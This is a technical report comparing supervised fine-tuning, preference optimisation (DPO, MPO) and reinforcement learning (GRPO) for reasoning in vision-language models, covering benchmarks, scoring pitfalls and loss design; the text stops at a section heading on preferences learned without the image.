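# Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for reasoning in vision-language models

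## What is being compared and how reasoning is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a question about a photograph, chart or diagram, it may answer directly or first write out the steps that lead to the answer. Researchers call these written steps a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

This report compares three ways of training a vision-language model to reason better. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce written solutions, preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has come to treat SFT as the inferior method, because several groups found that it leads models to memorise their training data or even makes later reinforcement learning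 less effective. The paper's own experiments favour SFT when the model is weak or the data are few. Such disagreements often arise because groups started from different models or counted correct answers differently.

### The parts of the model and the order of training

The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into numerical feature vectors. A connector, often a small network called a projector, converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) calls the encoder's features *z* and the output of the connector *P* *P(z)*, which is a list of *N* vectors of length *D*, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for its own words. These *N* vectors are the visual tokens. The language model processes them together with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words,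 and generates its reply one token at a time.

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists four usual training stages: pretraining the vision encoder, aligning the connector with an existing language model, supervised instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning. During alignment, developers usually freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector. According to *V-GIFT* (2026), the standard data for this stage is a large collection of captioned images. Instruction tuning then uses questions and requests about images, paired with answers. Some developers update the whole model at this point, while others keep the encoder frozen. Both stages train the model to make the right text more probable, and the loss covers only text. Misreading a diagram therefore increases the loss only when it changes what the model writes.

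The stages differ greatly in the amount of data they use. *LoopVL* (2026), a recent model with a full pipeline of this kind, was trained on 16.81 billion tokens in the supervised stage and 0.006 billion in the reinforcement learning that followed, a ratio of about 2,800 to one. This is partly because the model writes its own responses during reinforcement learning, so the data set needs to supply little more than questions and answers.

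Instruction tuning is a form of SFT. Most studies that compare SFT with reinforcement learning start from a model that has already been instruction-tuned, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's open model with seven billion parameters, and then train it further on reasoning traces. The "base" model in their tables can therefore already follow instructions.

### One geometry question, from image to answer

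A model might be given a drawing of a triangle ABC, with tick marks showing that sides AB and AC are equal and the angle at A labelled "40°", and asked for the angle at B. In a good trace, the model would reason that the angles at B and C are equal because AB equals AC, that together they make 140° because the three angles sum to 180°, and that the angle at B is therefore 70°. A direct answer would be just "70°".

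A perception error occurs when the model misreads the figure. If it reads 46° at corner A instead of 40°, it will answer 67° even if every later step is correct. The encoder may not have preserved the fine detail in the visual tokens, or the language model may not have used it. A reasoning error occurs after the model has read both facts correctly, for example if it subtracts 40 from 180 but does not halve the result. Both errors lower an accuracy score in the same way, although better reasoning would not correct the first.

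Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, built a benchmark that can separate them. They sorted the text of each problem into descriptive information (here, that ABC is a triangle), implicit properties (AB equals AC) and essential conditions (the 40°). Annotators then produced six versions of every problem:

- The text-dominant version states everything in words and also shows the diagram.
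- The text-only version has the same words and no diagram.
- The text-lite version leaves out the description.
- The vision-intensive version leaves out the implicit properties as well.
- The vision-dominant version restores the implicit properties to the text but prints the measurements only in the drawing.
- The vision-only version puts even the question inside the image.

A model that scores well on the text-dominant version and badly on the vision-only one has trouble with perception. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested relied heavily on the text. Two, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, scored 5.1 and 5.6 percentage points higher without the diagram. So a higher score after further training may reflect better reasoning about the written question, with no improvement in reading the diagram.

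### What each method learns from

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written solutions. Each example pairs an image and a question with a full reasoning trace and answer, and training raises the probability of that text token by token. People can write the solutions, but most current approaches take them from a more advanced model, according to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on language models.

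Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Hao and colleagues say DPO is appealing because it takes fewer resources than the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a separate reward model. Mixed preference optimisation (MPO) adds two losses to DPO, one that scores each response on its own and a supervised loss on the preferred response.

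Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores on its own attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several responses to one question, called rollouts, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is usually a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by a rule. Yu and colleagues give a weight of 0.9 to whether the final answer matches the known one and 0.1 to whether the response follows the required format. If three of eight rollouts on the triangle question give the correct answer, 70°, training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. The method needs a known answer but no worked solution, and the reward does not score the steps in the trace themselves.

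The methods also differ in where their training text comes from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model, and off-policy data come from another model or from an earlier version of the same one. GRPO stays close to on-policy data because it draws new rollouts throughout training. SFT on a larger model's solutions is off-policy, and may train the model towards wording and steps that it would hardly ever have produced. DPO often falls in between because researchers can sample the pairs from the starting model, but the pairs go out of date as training changes it. These terms describe the data, so a single method can use both kinds. Yu and colleagues took their SFT solutions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also one of the four models they trained, so some of its training solutions came from its own starting version.

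Optimising for a score or a preference can change a model a lot and weaken skills that the score does not cover. The common safeguard is to compare the model during training with a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A KL penalty measures how far the probabilities that the two models give to the same text differ, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, and penalises the trained model for the difference. A coefficient sets the size of the penalty. If it is very high, the model barely changes, and neither does its reasoning. DPO builds the comparison with the reference model into its loss, while some variants of GRPO drop the penalty.

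### How studies score reasoning

Most studies report final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the known one. The reply may be a long paragraph, so evaluators must first extract the answer. Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *MathVista*, used GPT-4 to extract the short answer, then converted it to the required format and compared it with the key. In a trial on 200 examples, the extraction was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues used an external language model to find the base model's answers, but for trained models they took the text between the answer markers specified in the prompt. A trained model that misplaces the markers could therefore be marked wrong for an answer that would have been accepted from the base model. With this scoring, comparing two trained models is safer than comparing a trained model with its base.

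Accuracy also depends on whether the model answers directly or after writing a reasoning trace. Running one model both ways on the same questions shows what the trace adds. Comparing a base model's direct answers with a trained model's traces mixes the effect of training with the effect of writing out the steps. Labels do not always show which way a model was run. On *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 75.10% with "thinking" and 71.52% without. The standard prompt on that test includes an instruction to think step by step, so the 3.6-point gap does not measure a trace against a direct answer.

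Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. When *p* is 0.1, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while 32 attempts include a success about 97% of the time. Pass@k helps to show whether training has made a model more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally, which raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large *k* about the same, or has enabled it to solve new questions, which raises both. It is less informative for multiple-choice questions, which make up more than half of both MathVista and MathVerse, because eight random guesses among four options include the correct one 90% of the time.

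None of these figures depends on what the trace contains. To score the trace itself, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 list the key steps in a model's output without seeing the question or the correct answer, to keep it from solving the problem itself. They then gave GPT-4 the question, the diagram and the correct answer and had it mark each step. A solution with sound steps and a mistake at the end earns partial credit. But the judge is also a vision-language model, so it can misread the diagram too.

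### The benchmarks

MathVista is the broadest of the mathematical tests. Its 6,141 questions come from 31 data sets and cover charts, tables, function plots, geometry and ordinary photographs. On a subset of 1,000 questions (testmini), people with at least a high-school diploma scored 60.3%. MathVision is harder and more purely mathematical. In *MATH-Vision*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 3,040 problems from real competitions, in 16 subjects and at five levels of difficulty, and report a human average of 68.82%. MathVerse has 2,612 high-school problems in plane geometry, solid geometry and functions, each in the six versions described above. We-Math, also a set of visual mathematics problems, splits the multi-step ones into their component steps to show whether a model that solves the whole problem can solve the parts. M3CoT goes beyond mathematics, with science and common-sense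 questions that take several steps and require the image.

MMMU consists of college-level questions in 30 subjects, from art and design to engineering, so the score depends a good deal on specialist knowledge. Its successor, *MMMU-Pro*, by Yue, Zheng and colleagues, is harder to solve without the picture. It removes the questions that text-only models could answer, adds answer options and introduces a setting in which the question appears inside the image.

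Training sets and tests sometimes draw on the same sources. Yu and colleagues trained on datasets including GeoQA, Geometry3K and GEOS, and 1,376 of the 2,612 MathVerse problems come from those three. Even if no problem appears in both, a good MathVerse score after such training is weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem.

The small open models in most of these comparisons are far behind the state of the art. On MathVision, the 2026 model card of *Kimi K3*, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.8% without tools. The leaderboard that Wang and colleagues maintain lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 25.1%. Newer small models have also improved. *MMVistaReason* (2026) reports 82.4% on a reduced MathVerse set for a nine-billion-parameter model, whereas Yu and colleagues, using their own scoring scripts, measured 39.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B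 before further training. Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have saturated. Small models remain useful for comparing methods because a university group can afford to train the same one several times under matched conditions. However, a result at this scale may not hold for a much stronger model.

### Two ways to misread a result

Differences in percentage points are easily confused with relative differences. Lu and colleagues write that GPT-4V outperformed Bard, Google's chatbot of the time, "by 15.1%". The scores were 49.9% and 34.8%, so the gap is 15.1 percentage points, or 43% of Bard's score. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, SFT raised Qwen2-VL-2B from 20.8% to 29.0% on MathVerse and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 39.3% to 50.2%. The larger model gained more in points (10.9 against 8.2), but the smaller one gained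 more relative to its starting score (39% against 28%). Gaps of about one point may be noise. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point on a test of 1,700 questions, and it is closer to 1.5 points on the 1,000 questions of testmini.

The other mistake is to take a right answer as proof of sound reasoning. Suppose the trace for the triangle had given the exterior angle at C as 110° and subtracted 40° to get 70° for the angle at B, because an exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. The theorem and the subtraction are correct, but no 110° appears in the drawing. Final-answer accuracy and a verifiable reward would both give this trace full marks. Lu and colleagues found real cases when they hired people to check 250 of Bard's replies. In 8.1% of the replies, the answer was right but the explanation was completely wrong, and in another 6.8% the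 explanation was partly wrong. In one of these replies, about an isosceles triangle, Bard misidentified the symbols in the diagram and applied the law of cosines where the problem depended on the triangle's equal sides, but still arrived at the correct answer, 12.

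## Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces

The loss in supervised fine-tuning adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the written solution. For a solution of $T$ tokens, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey that deals mostly with text-only work, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

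For a vision-language model, $x$ is the image and the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the written solution, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula treats all tokens alike, so in a solution to the triangle problem, a low probability for "40°" adds as much to the loss as the same probability for "therefore".

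### Teacher forcing

During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a correct written solution, even if it would have written something different itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use, the model continues its own text, which may contain mistakes. If it misreads the triangle and writes that the angle at A is 46°, it has had little practice in going back to check, because the training solutions contain few examples of what to write after a false statement. The survey calls this weakness exposure bias. Other papers call it distribution shift, because the text the model continues in use differs from the text in training.

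The risk of error grows with the length of the output. If each token has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer, a direct answer of 10 tokens avoids such errors with probability $0.995^{10}$, or 95%, and a trace of 300 tokens with probability $0.995^{300}$, or 22%. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. In real models, one misreading makes later errors more likely, but models sometimes correct themselves. If the model corrected half of its errors, 47% of 300-token traces would have no uncorrected errors. The calculation also ignores the benefit of breaking the problem into easier steps, which is the reason for writing a trace.

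### The gap between traces and direct answers

A result from late 2024 made this the standard explanation for weak reasoning in open vision-language models. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested several of these models on MathVista, and most scored lower with a reasoning trace than with a direct answer. InternVL2-8B, for example, scored 58.3% with direct answers and 56.8% with traces. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to teacher forcing, because a longer answer gives the model's output more room to drift from the text it was trained on. The correct step-by-step solutions they sampled from InternVL2 models averaged 300 tokens, so the length used in the calculation above is realistic.

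A gap of 1.5 points on 1,000 questions is about the size of the noise, so the pattern across models matters more than this one result. The gap is also tiny compared with the difference between 95% and 22%. If a 300-token trace gave no benefit, one fatal slip about every 11,000 tokens would be enough to produce the gap. The two scores are consistent with either such slips being rare or their being common but nearly offset by the benefit of writing out the steps.

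The LLaVA-Reasoner paper favours a rival explanation, that the models' training data held mostly short answers. A model trained on many thousands of one-word answers about charts and few worked solutions could do badly at worked solutions whatever loss function was used.

Ordinary SFT on plenty of good traces could help distinguish the two explanations. The gap should close if the data were the problem, but persist and widen as traces get longer if teacher forcing were. Another test is to give the model the first half of a correct trace and compare its accuracy with that of a model continuing its own first half. A third is to keep the responses fixed and change only the loss, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared SFT with MPO.

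*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) provides some evidence on late errors. It examines Vision-R1, which was trained on a large set of traces. The experimenters interrupted the model's reasoning at chosen points and asked for an immediate answer. In some cases the early answer was right, but the full trace went on to misread a chart or describe something that was not there. A shortage of training traces is an unlikely cause, and the late errors fit the drift account. But Vision-R1 also went through reinforcement learning, so the result does not isolate the effect of the SFT loss.

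### Where the traces come from

Three sources of traces are common. A stronger vision-language model can write them directly from the image, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B did in the 2025 experiments by Yu and colleagues. The model that supplies the text is called the teacher. In this case, the teacher receives the image but makes perception errors of its own.

Developers can also generate traces with the model being trained, by sampling several solutions to each question and keeping those that end in the known answer. These traces are close to what the model would write anyway, which narrows the difference between training and use. However, the method yields nothing on questions the model never solves, and it keeps traces that reached the right answer by luck. *OpenVLThinker* (Deng, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combined this approach with GRPO. After each round of reinforcement learning, the improved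 model wrote new solutions, and the developers trained the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 that had passed an answer check.

For their first round, Deng and colleagues instead used a text-only reasoner, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the open reasoning model that prompted much of this work in early 2025. Because the reasoner could not accept images, a small vision-language model described each image in detail, and the reasoner received the description and the question. Deng and colleagues sampled four traces per question and kept the shortest one with a correct answer. *Vision-R1* also pairs an existing vision-language model with DeepSeek-R1 to build its training set.

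Captions lose information. If the caption of the triangle leaves out the tick marks, the teacher can reach 70° only by guessing that the triangle is isosceles. Checking the answers removes many failures but also biases the data towards questions that can be answered from a caption. Deng and colleagues obtained many correct traces for TabMWP, whose questions are about tables, and fewer for the diagrams of Geometry3K.

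*VOLD* (Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid, 2025) avoids captions by training a vision-language model on text problems alone. The teacher then has all the information needed to answer each question, but the traces contain no examples of how to interpret an image.

### The VLAA-Thinking experiments

In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case against SFT. They built a data set called VLAA-Thinking from nine existing collections of image questions. For most collections, a GPT-4 model captioned each image, and DeepSeek-R1 received the caption and the question. Some collections supplied further information, such as the instructions used to construct a synthetic scene. R1 was instructed to answer as if it were looking at the image and never to mention a caption. GPT-3.5 then replaced any remaining references to a caption with references to the image, and an automatic check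 removed traces with wrong answers.

The resulting traces describe looking at images that were never viewed. One trace about a scientific chart uses the words "From what I can see" when reporting a downward trend in the red dots. Another, about coloured solids, contains the sentence "The image only refers to the sphere as a ball-like object", which makes sense only as a description of a caption.

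Chen and colleagues assigned 126,413 examples to SFT and 25,195 to reinforcement learning. They reserved the harder examples for reinforcement learning, identifying them by signs of self-correction, which they call "aha moments". To find these, they searched for strings such as "wait", "double-check" and "again", which would also have matched the "again" in "against". Only about a fifth of the SFT examples came from the two mathematical collections. The largest groups were photographs from Visual Genome and figures from scientific papers.

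They trained four instruction-tuned models, the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, for about one pass over the data, with the vision encoder frozen. They tested the models on MathVista, MathVision, the vision-only version of MathVerse, We-Math, DynaMath (which varies the details of each question) and LogicVista (a set of visual logic problems). Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored as follows.

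| Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| SFT, 25,000 examples | 21.6 |
| SFT, 55,000 examples with "aha moments" | 21.3 |
| SFT, 126,000 examples | 12.7 |
| GRPO without SFT | 35.4 |

Across the four models, SFT on the smaller set lowered scores by 32.2% relative to the starting score, and SFT on the full set lowered them by 47.0%. The drop on the full set was similar for the two 7B models (45.4%) and the two smaller ones (47.2%).

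Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to "pseudo reasoning paths". They argue that SFT teaches a model to imitate the style of expert reasoning, such as hesitating and announcing a second check, without the underlying ability. The printed examples do show long, wavering traces that end in errors, but the scores support the explanation less well. Training on 55,000 examples full of self-correction ("aha moments") lowered scores almost exactly as much as training on 25,000 examples chosen to exclude it. The worst result came from the full set, which was also meant to exclude self-correction, so imitated "aha moments" cannot be the main cause of that result.

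SFT also hurt performance when used as a cold start for GRPO. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 28.8% before any of this training and 32.5% after GRPO alone, but only 19.8% when SFT on 25,000 examples came first. The version without instruction tuning lost less, scoring 30.7% after GRPO alone and 25.7% with SFT first. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, even 5,000 examples of SFT before GRPO led to an average drop of 13.5%, and the result with 10,000 examples was only slightly better.

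In the training curves, the model without SFT rose from an average reward of about 0.05 to about 0.5 during reinforcement learning. The model first trained on 10,000 SFT examples started higher, at about 0.20, but finished at about 0.35, and it wrote the longest responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT raises the starting reward but lowers the maximum the model can reach, because the model explores fewer ways of solving a problem. However, reinforcement learning lasted only 49 steps, so the curves cannot show where longer training would have led.

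GRPO on its own raised the average scores of three of the four models by 2.4 to 3.7 points, while Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 20.5% to 20.3%. The reward combined rules, such as matching an option letter or a number, with scores from a reward model for open-ended questions. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the rules alone raised the average of three benchmarks from 25.3% to 29.1%, and adding the reward model raised it to 31.5%. The trained models began to write "wait" and "double-check" without having seen R1's traces, but models that did so more often did not score higher. Some of the gain may come from images the models saw in training, since Bousselham and colleagues report that about 40% of the training images overlap with the evaluation sets.

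In their preprint, Chen and colleagues call SFT incompatible with GRPO in multimodal reasoning. In the abstract of the journal version, published later in 2025, they still report that combining the two hurts performance, but add that SFT can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions and that a minimal amount of data is enough. Based on the preprint's figures, that amount would have to be fewer than 5,000 examples for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

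### Other causes of the decline

These experiments changed several things at once. The teacher worked without the images, the traces were long, and the scoring penalised long responses. Each of these could lower accuracy even if nothing were wrong with the SFT loss.

The later conference version of *OpenVLThinker* attributes the decline after SFT on text-only reasoners' traces to the first of these, imprecise visual grounding. A comparison with VOLD gives this some support. Bousselham and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but for text problems that R1 could read in full. After SFT, the average over eight visual benchmarks fell by about one point, from 37.9% to 37.0%. Long R1 traces and the ordinary loss therefore do not by themselves produce a drop of 10 or 19 points.

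Yet training on traces from a teacher that never saw the images does not always reduce accuracy. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5-VL-3B on traces from the Vision-R1 collection, which DeepSeek-R1 had also written from descriptions. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.0% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 69.0% to 71.4% on IconQA, which uses simple diagrams. Improvement was much easier because the training questions came from the same two sources as the test questions. Captions also probably describe icon diagrams better than geometry figures. Chen and colleagues excluded the GeoQA170K geometry problems from their SFT set because the captions persistently contained invented details. None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing the teacher the images, which would require keeping the questions and trace lengths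 the same.

Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence on length. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three versions of their caption-based traces and measured accuracy on MathVista, where the model had scored 68.5% before this training.

- With unfiltered traces, accuracy fell to 48.4%.
- Without traces of more than 500 words, it was 55.0%.
- With each trace cut off at the first phrase such as "Wait" or "But wait", and only the final answer kept after that point, it was 62.5%.

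Editing the traces recovered 14 of the 20 points lost, with the loss function and the type of teacher unchanged. This does not show that length was the only cause. Deng and colleagues suspect that the traces were repetitive because the captions left out information. If so, the cuts also removed passages where the teacher had difficulty with a poor description. These figures do not explain the remaining six-point drop.

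Work on text-only models points the same way, though the effect seems to depend on which teacher wrote the traces. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that deleting a random 20% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's traces before training Qwen3-8B on them raised its score on BeyondAIME, a competition-mathematics test, by a relative 5.0%. The same kind of deletion did much more damage to traces from another teacher, gpt-oss-120b. R1's traces seem to contain a lot of redundant text, and a rule for shortening them may not suit traces from other teachers.

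Whether long traces help also depends on the difficulty of the task. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* reports that SFT on long traces helps vision-language models on hard questions but makes them verbose and less accurate on easy ones. For fine-grained image classification, which requires close attention to visual detail but little reasoning, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that SFT on answers alone consistently outperforms SFT on traces.

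Chen and colleagues may have underestimated models that write long responses, because they limited each response to 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words of English. A model that has learned to write R1-style traces may reach that limit before it states an answer, leaving nothing to mark as correct. They do not report how often this happened, but one of their results makes it look likely. After SFT on the full set, the Qwen2.5-VL models lost up to 97.9% of their scores on We-Math and DynaMath. Both scores are strict, but missing answers would produce a near-total loss like this. The limit also favours GRPO without SFT, which gave the shortest responses. Rescoring the same models with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how much of the decline is real. Some of it must be, because Deng and colleagues found a fall of 20 points on MathVista with a different scoring procedure.

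The comparison behind the finding that more data made things worse varied the kind of example as well as the number. Chen and colleagues chose the 25,000 examples in the small set for their high perplexity, meaning that two Qwen models assigned the text especially low probability. The small set was therefore the part of the data least like the models' own output. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes methods that do the opposite, selecting the teacher responses to which the model being trained assigns the highest probability. It also cites studies in which several passes over the data are important, whereas Chen and colleagues made only one pass.

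In *Through the Valley* (2025), text-only models from several families lost accuracy after SFT on 8,000 long traces, while their responses grew sharply longer, then recovered as the data increased. Larger models recovered faster. After 32,000 traces, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reached 66% accuracy with responses of about 4,000 tokens, while the 7B version reached 53% with about 5,000. Chen and colleagues saw no such recovery at 126,000 examples. Because the loss was of the same kind in both cases, the contrast again suggests a problem with Chen and colleagues' traces or scoring. Studies whose teacher models received the images, such as Yu and colleagues (2025), report that SFT raises accuracy.

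### Changing the loss

Some researchers keep the traces but change how much each part counts toward the loss. Perek and colleagues report that the average trace in the Vision-R1 data is 150 times as long as the answer. Ordinary SFT averages the loss over all tokens, so the answer contributes less than 1% of the terms. A model can therefore reduce its loss considerably by imitating the style of the trace while still getting the answer wrong.

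Their method, SCALe, computes a separate average for each part. If $\bar{\ell}_r$ is the mean loss over the tokens of the reasoning trace and $\bar{\ell}_a$ the mean over those of the answer, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = w_r\,\bar{\ell}_r + w_a\,\bar{\ell}_a$$

The answer's weight $w_a$ stays at 1, while the trace's weight $w_r$ falls from 1 to 0.5 over training along a cosine curve, reaching 0.75 at the halfway point. The answer's share of the total weight so rises from a half to two thirds, however long the trace is. Perek and colleagues also count the marker that closes the trace as part of the answer, which strengthens the training signal for ending the trace.

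They tested SCALe on three models, with these exact-match accuracies in per cent:

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SCALe | SFT, then GRPO | SCALe, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, ScienceQA | 72.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, IconQA | 37.4 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ScienceQA | 77.7 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
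| Gemma-3-4B, IconQA | 36.7 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScienceQA | 80.6 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, IconQA | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

SCALe beat ordinary SFT in all six comparisons, by 0.15 to 2.4 points and by 0.9 on average. Most of these gains are small. Sampling noise alone is about 0.8 points on ScienceQA's 2,017 test questions, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any one difference. SCALe without reinforcement learning also matched or beat ordinary SFT followed by GRPO in five of the six cases, in about a seventh of the training time. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-3B on IconQA, where GRPO added nearly three points.

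Much of SCALe's benefit may come from models finishing their responses more often. On ScienceQA, LLaVA failed to give a marked answer in 4.8% of its responses after ordinary SFT and in 2.8% after SCALe. This two-point difference could account for most of its 2.4-point gain. The falling weight also seems to matter, at least when reinforcement learning follows. When Perek and colleagues kept both weights at 1, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 84.2% on ScienceQA after GRPO, lower than when the first stage was ordinary SFT or the full SCALe schedule.

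The survey describes many other ways to reweight tokens, mostly for text-only models. SFTKey goes further than SCALe and removes the trace from the loss entirely, so that only the answer tokens count. TALR gives each token a weight that shrinks exponentially as its loss grows, which limits how much very unlikely tokens can change the model. But the survey points out that a token can be unlikely either because it is noise or because it is a hard step, which in a visual problem might be the "40°" that the model has failed to read. Some methods that combine SFT with reinforcement learning have reported better results than plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but the survey cites work that traced part of this advantage to bugs in the training software.

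On-policy distillation removes the teacher forcing that reweighting leaves in place. Instead of continuing someone else's text, the model writes its own response, and a teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token, so the model is corrected on text it actually produces. Bousselham and colleagues added this to GRPO on text problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The method worked only after SFT on the teacher's traces. That SFT lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's MathVision score from 21.9% to 18.6%, perhaps because traces with wrong answers were left in. GRPO alone then raised the score to 24.0%, and GRPO with distillation raised it to 28.0%. When SFT used DeepSeek-R1's traces instead, the model's writing was too unlike Qwen3-8B's for the corrections to be informative, and adding distillation raised the score only from 24.4% to 24.5%.

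## Preference optimisation with DPO and MPO

Preference optimisation trains the model on good solutions, as SFT does, but also on examples of what to avoid. For the triangle problem, the preferred or "chosen" response might be a trace in which the model reads the angle at A as 40° and answers 70°, and the rejected response might be one in which it reads 46° and answers 67°.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

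Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they describe as complex and often unstable.

The derivation of DPO starts from the same aim, which is to earn reward without moving far from the reference model. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise, for a given input $x$, as

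$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image and the question, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

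$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the model:

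$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It sets the probability that someone prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same question, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Writing $\Delta$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of a response, the loss on one pair is

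$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_c - \beta \Delta_r\right)$$

Computing this requires only the probabilities that two models assign to two existing texts, so the model being trained does not have to generate anything. The quantity $\beta\Delta$ acts as the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

The log-ratio of a response starts at zero, rises if training makes the response more likely and falls if training makes it less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the loss behaves as follows.

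| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Loss | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 | about 7 times higher |
| −4 | −9 | 0.474 | about 55 times lower |

The last two rows have the same loss because the log-ratios differ by 5 in both. In the last row, however, the model has become much less likely to write the good solution. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses become more likely. The loss on the pair doesn't depend on whether these are other good solutions or a phrase repeated until the model reaches its length limit.

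Long traces are probably more vulnerable to this fall in probability than direct answers. Two traces for the same question tend to share a lot of wording, and DPO raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text with equal strength, so the two effects largely cancel on shared wording. If the traces open with identical sentences, the effects cancel exactly there, and the probability of those sentences can drift. A 55-fold fall spread evenly over 300 tokens would lower each token's probability by only about 1.3%, which might do little harm. If the fall is concentrated on a few tokens, such as those that end a step or introduce the answer, the model can go wrong at those points, and a one-word answer has few of them.

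Wang, Chen and colleagues, who developed MPO, trained InternVL2-8B with DPO on a large set of preference pairs. The chosen responses became more likely relative to the rejected ones, but the absolute probabilities of both fell. The trained model produced gibberish or repetition in 16.4% of its responses, from which no answer could be extracted. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response cut this to 0.4%.

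### Preferences learned without the image

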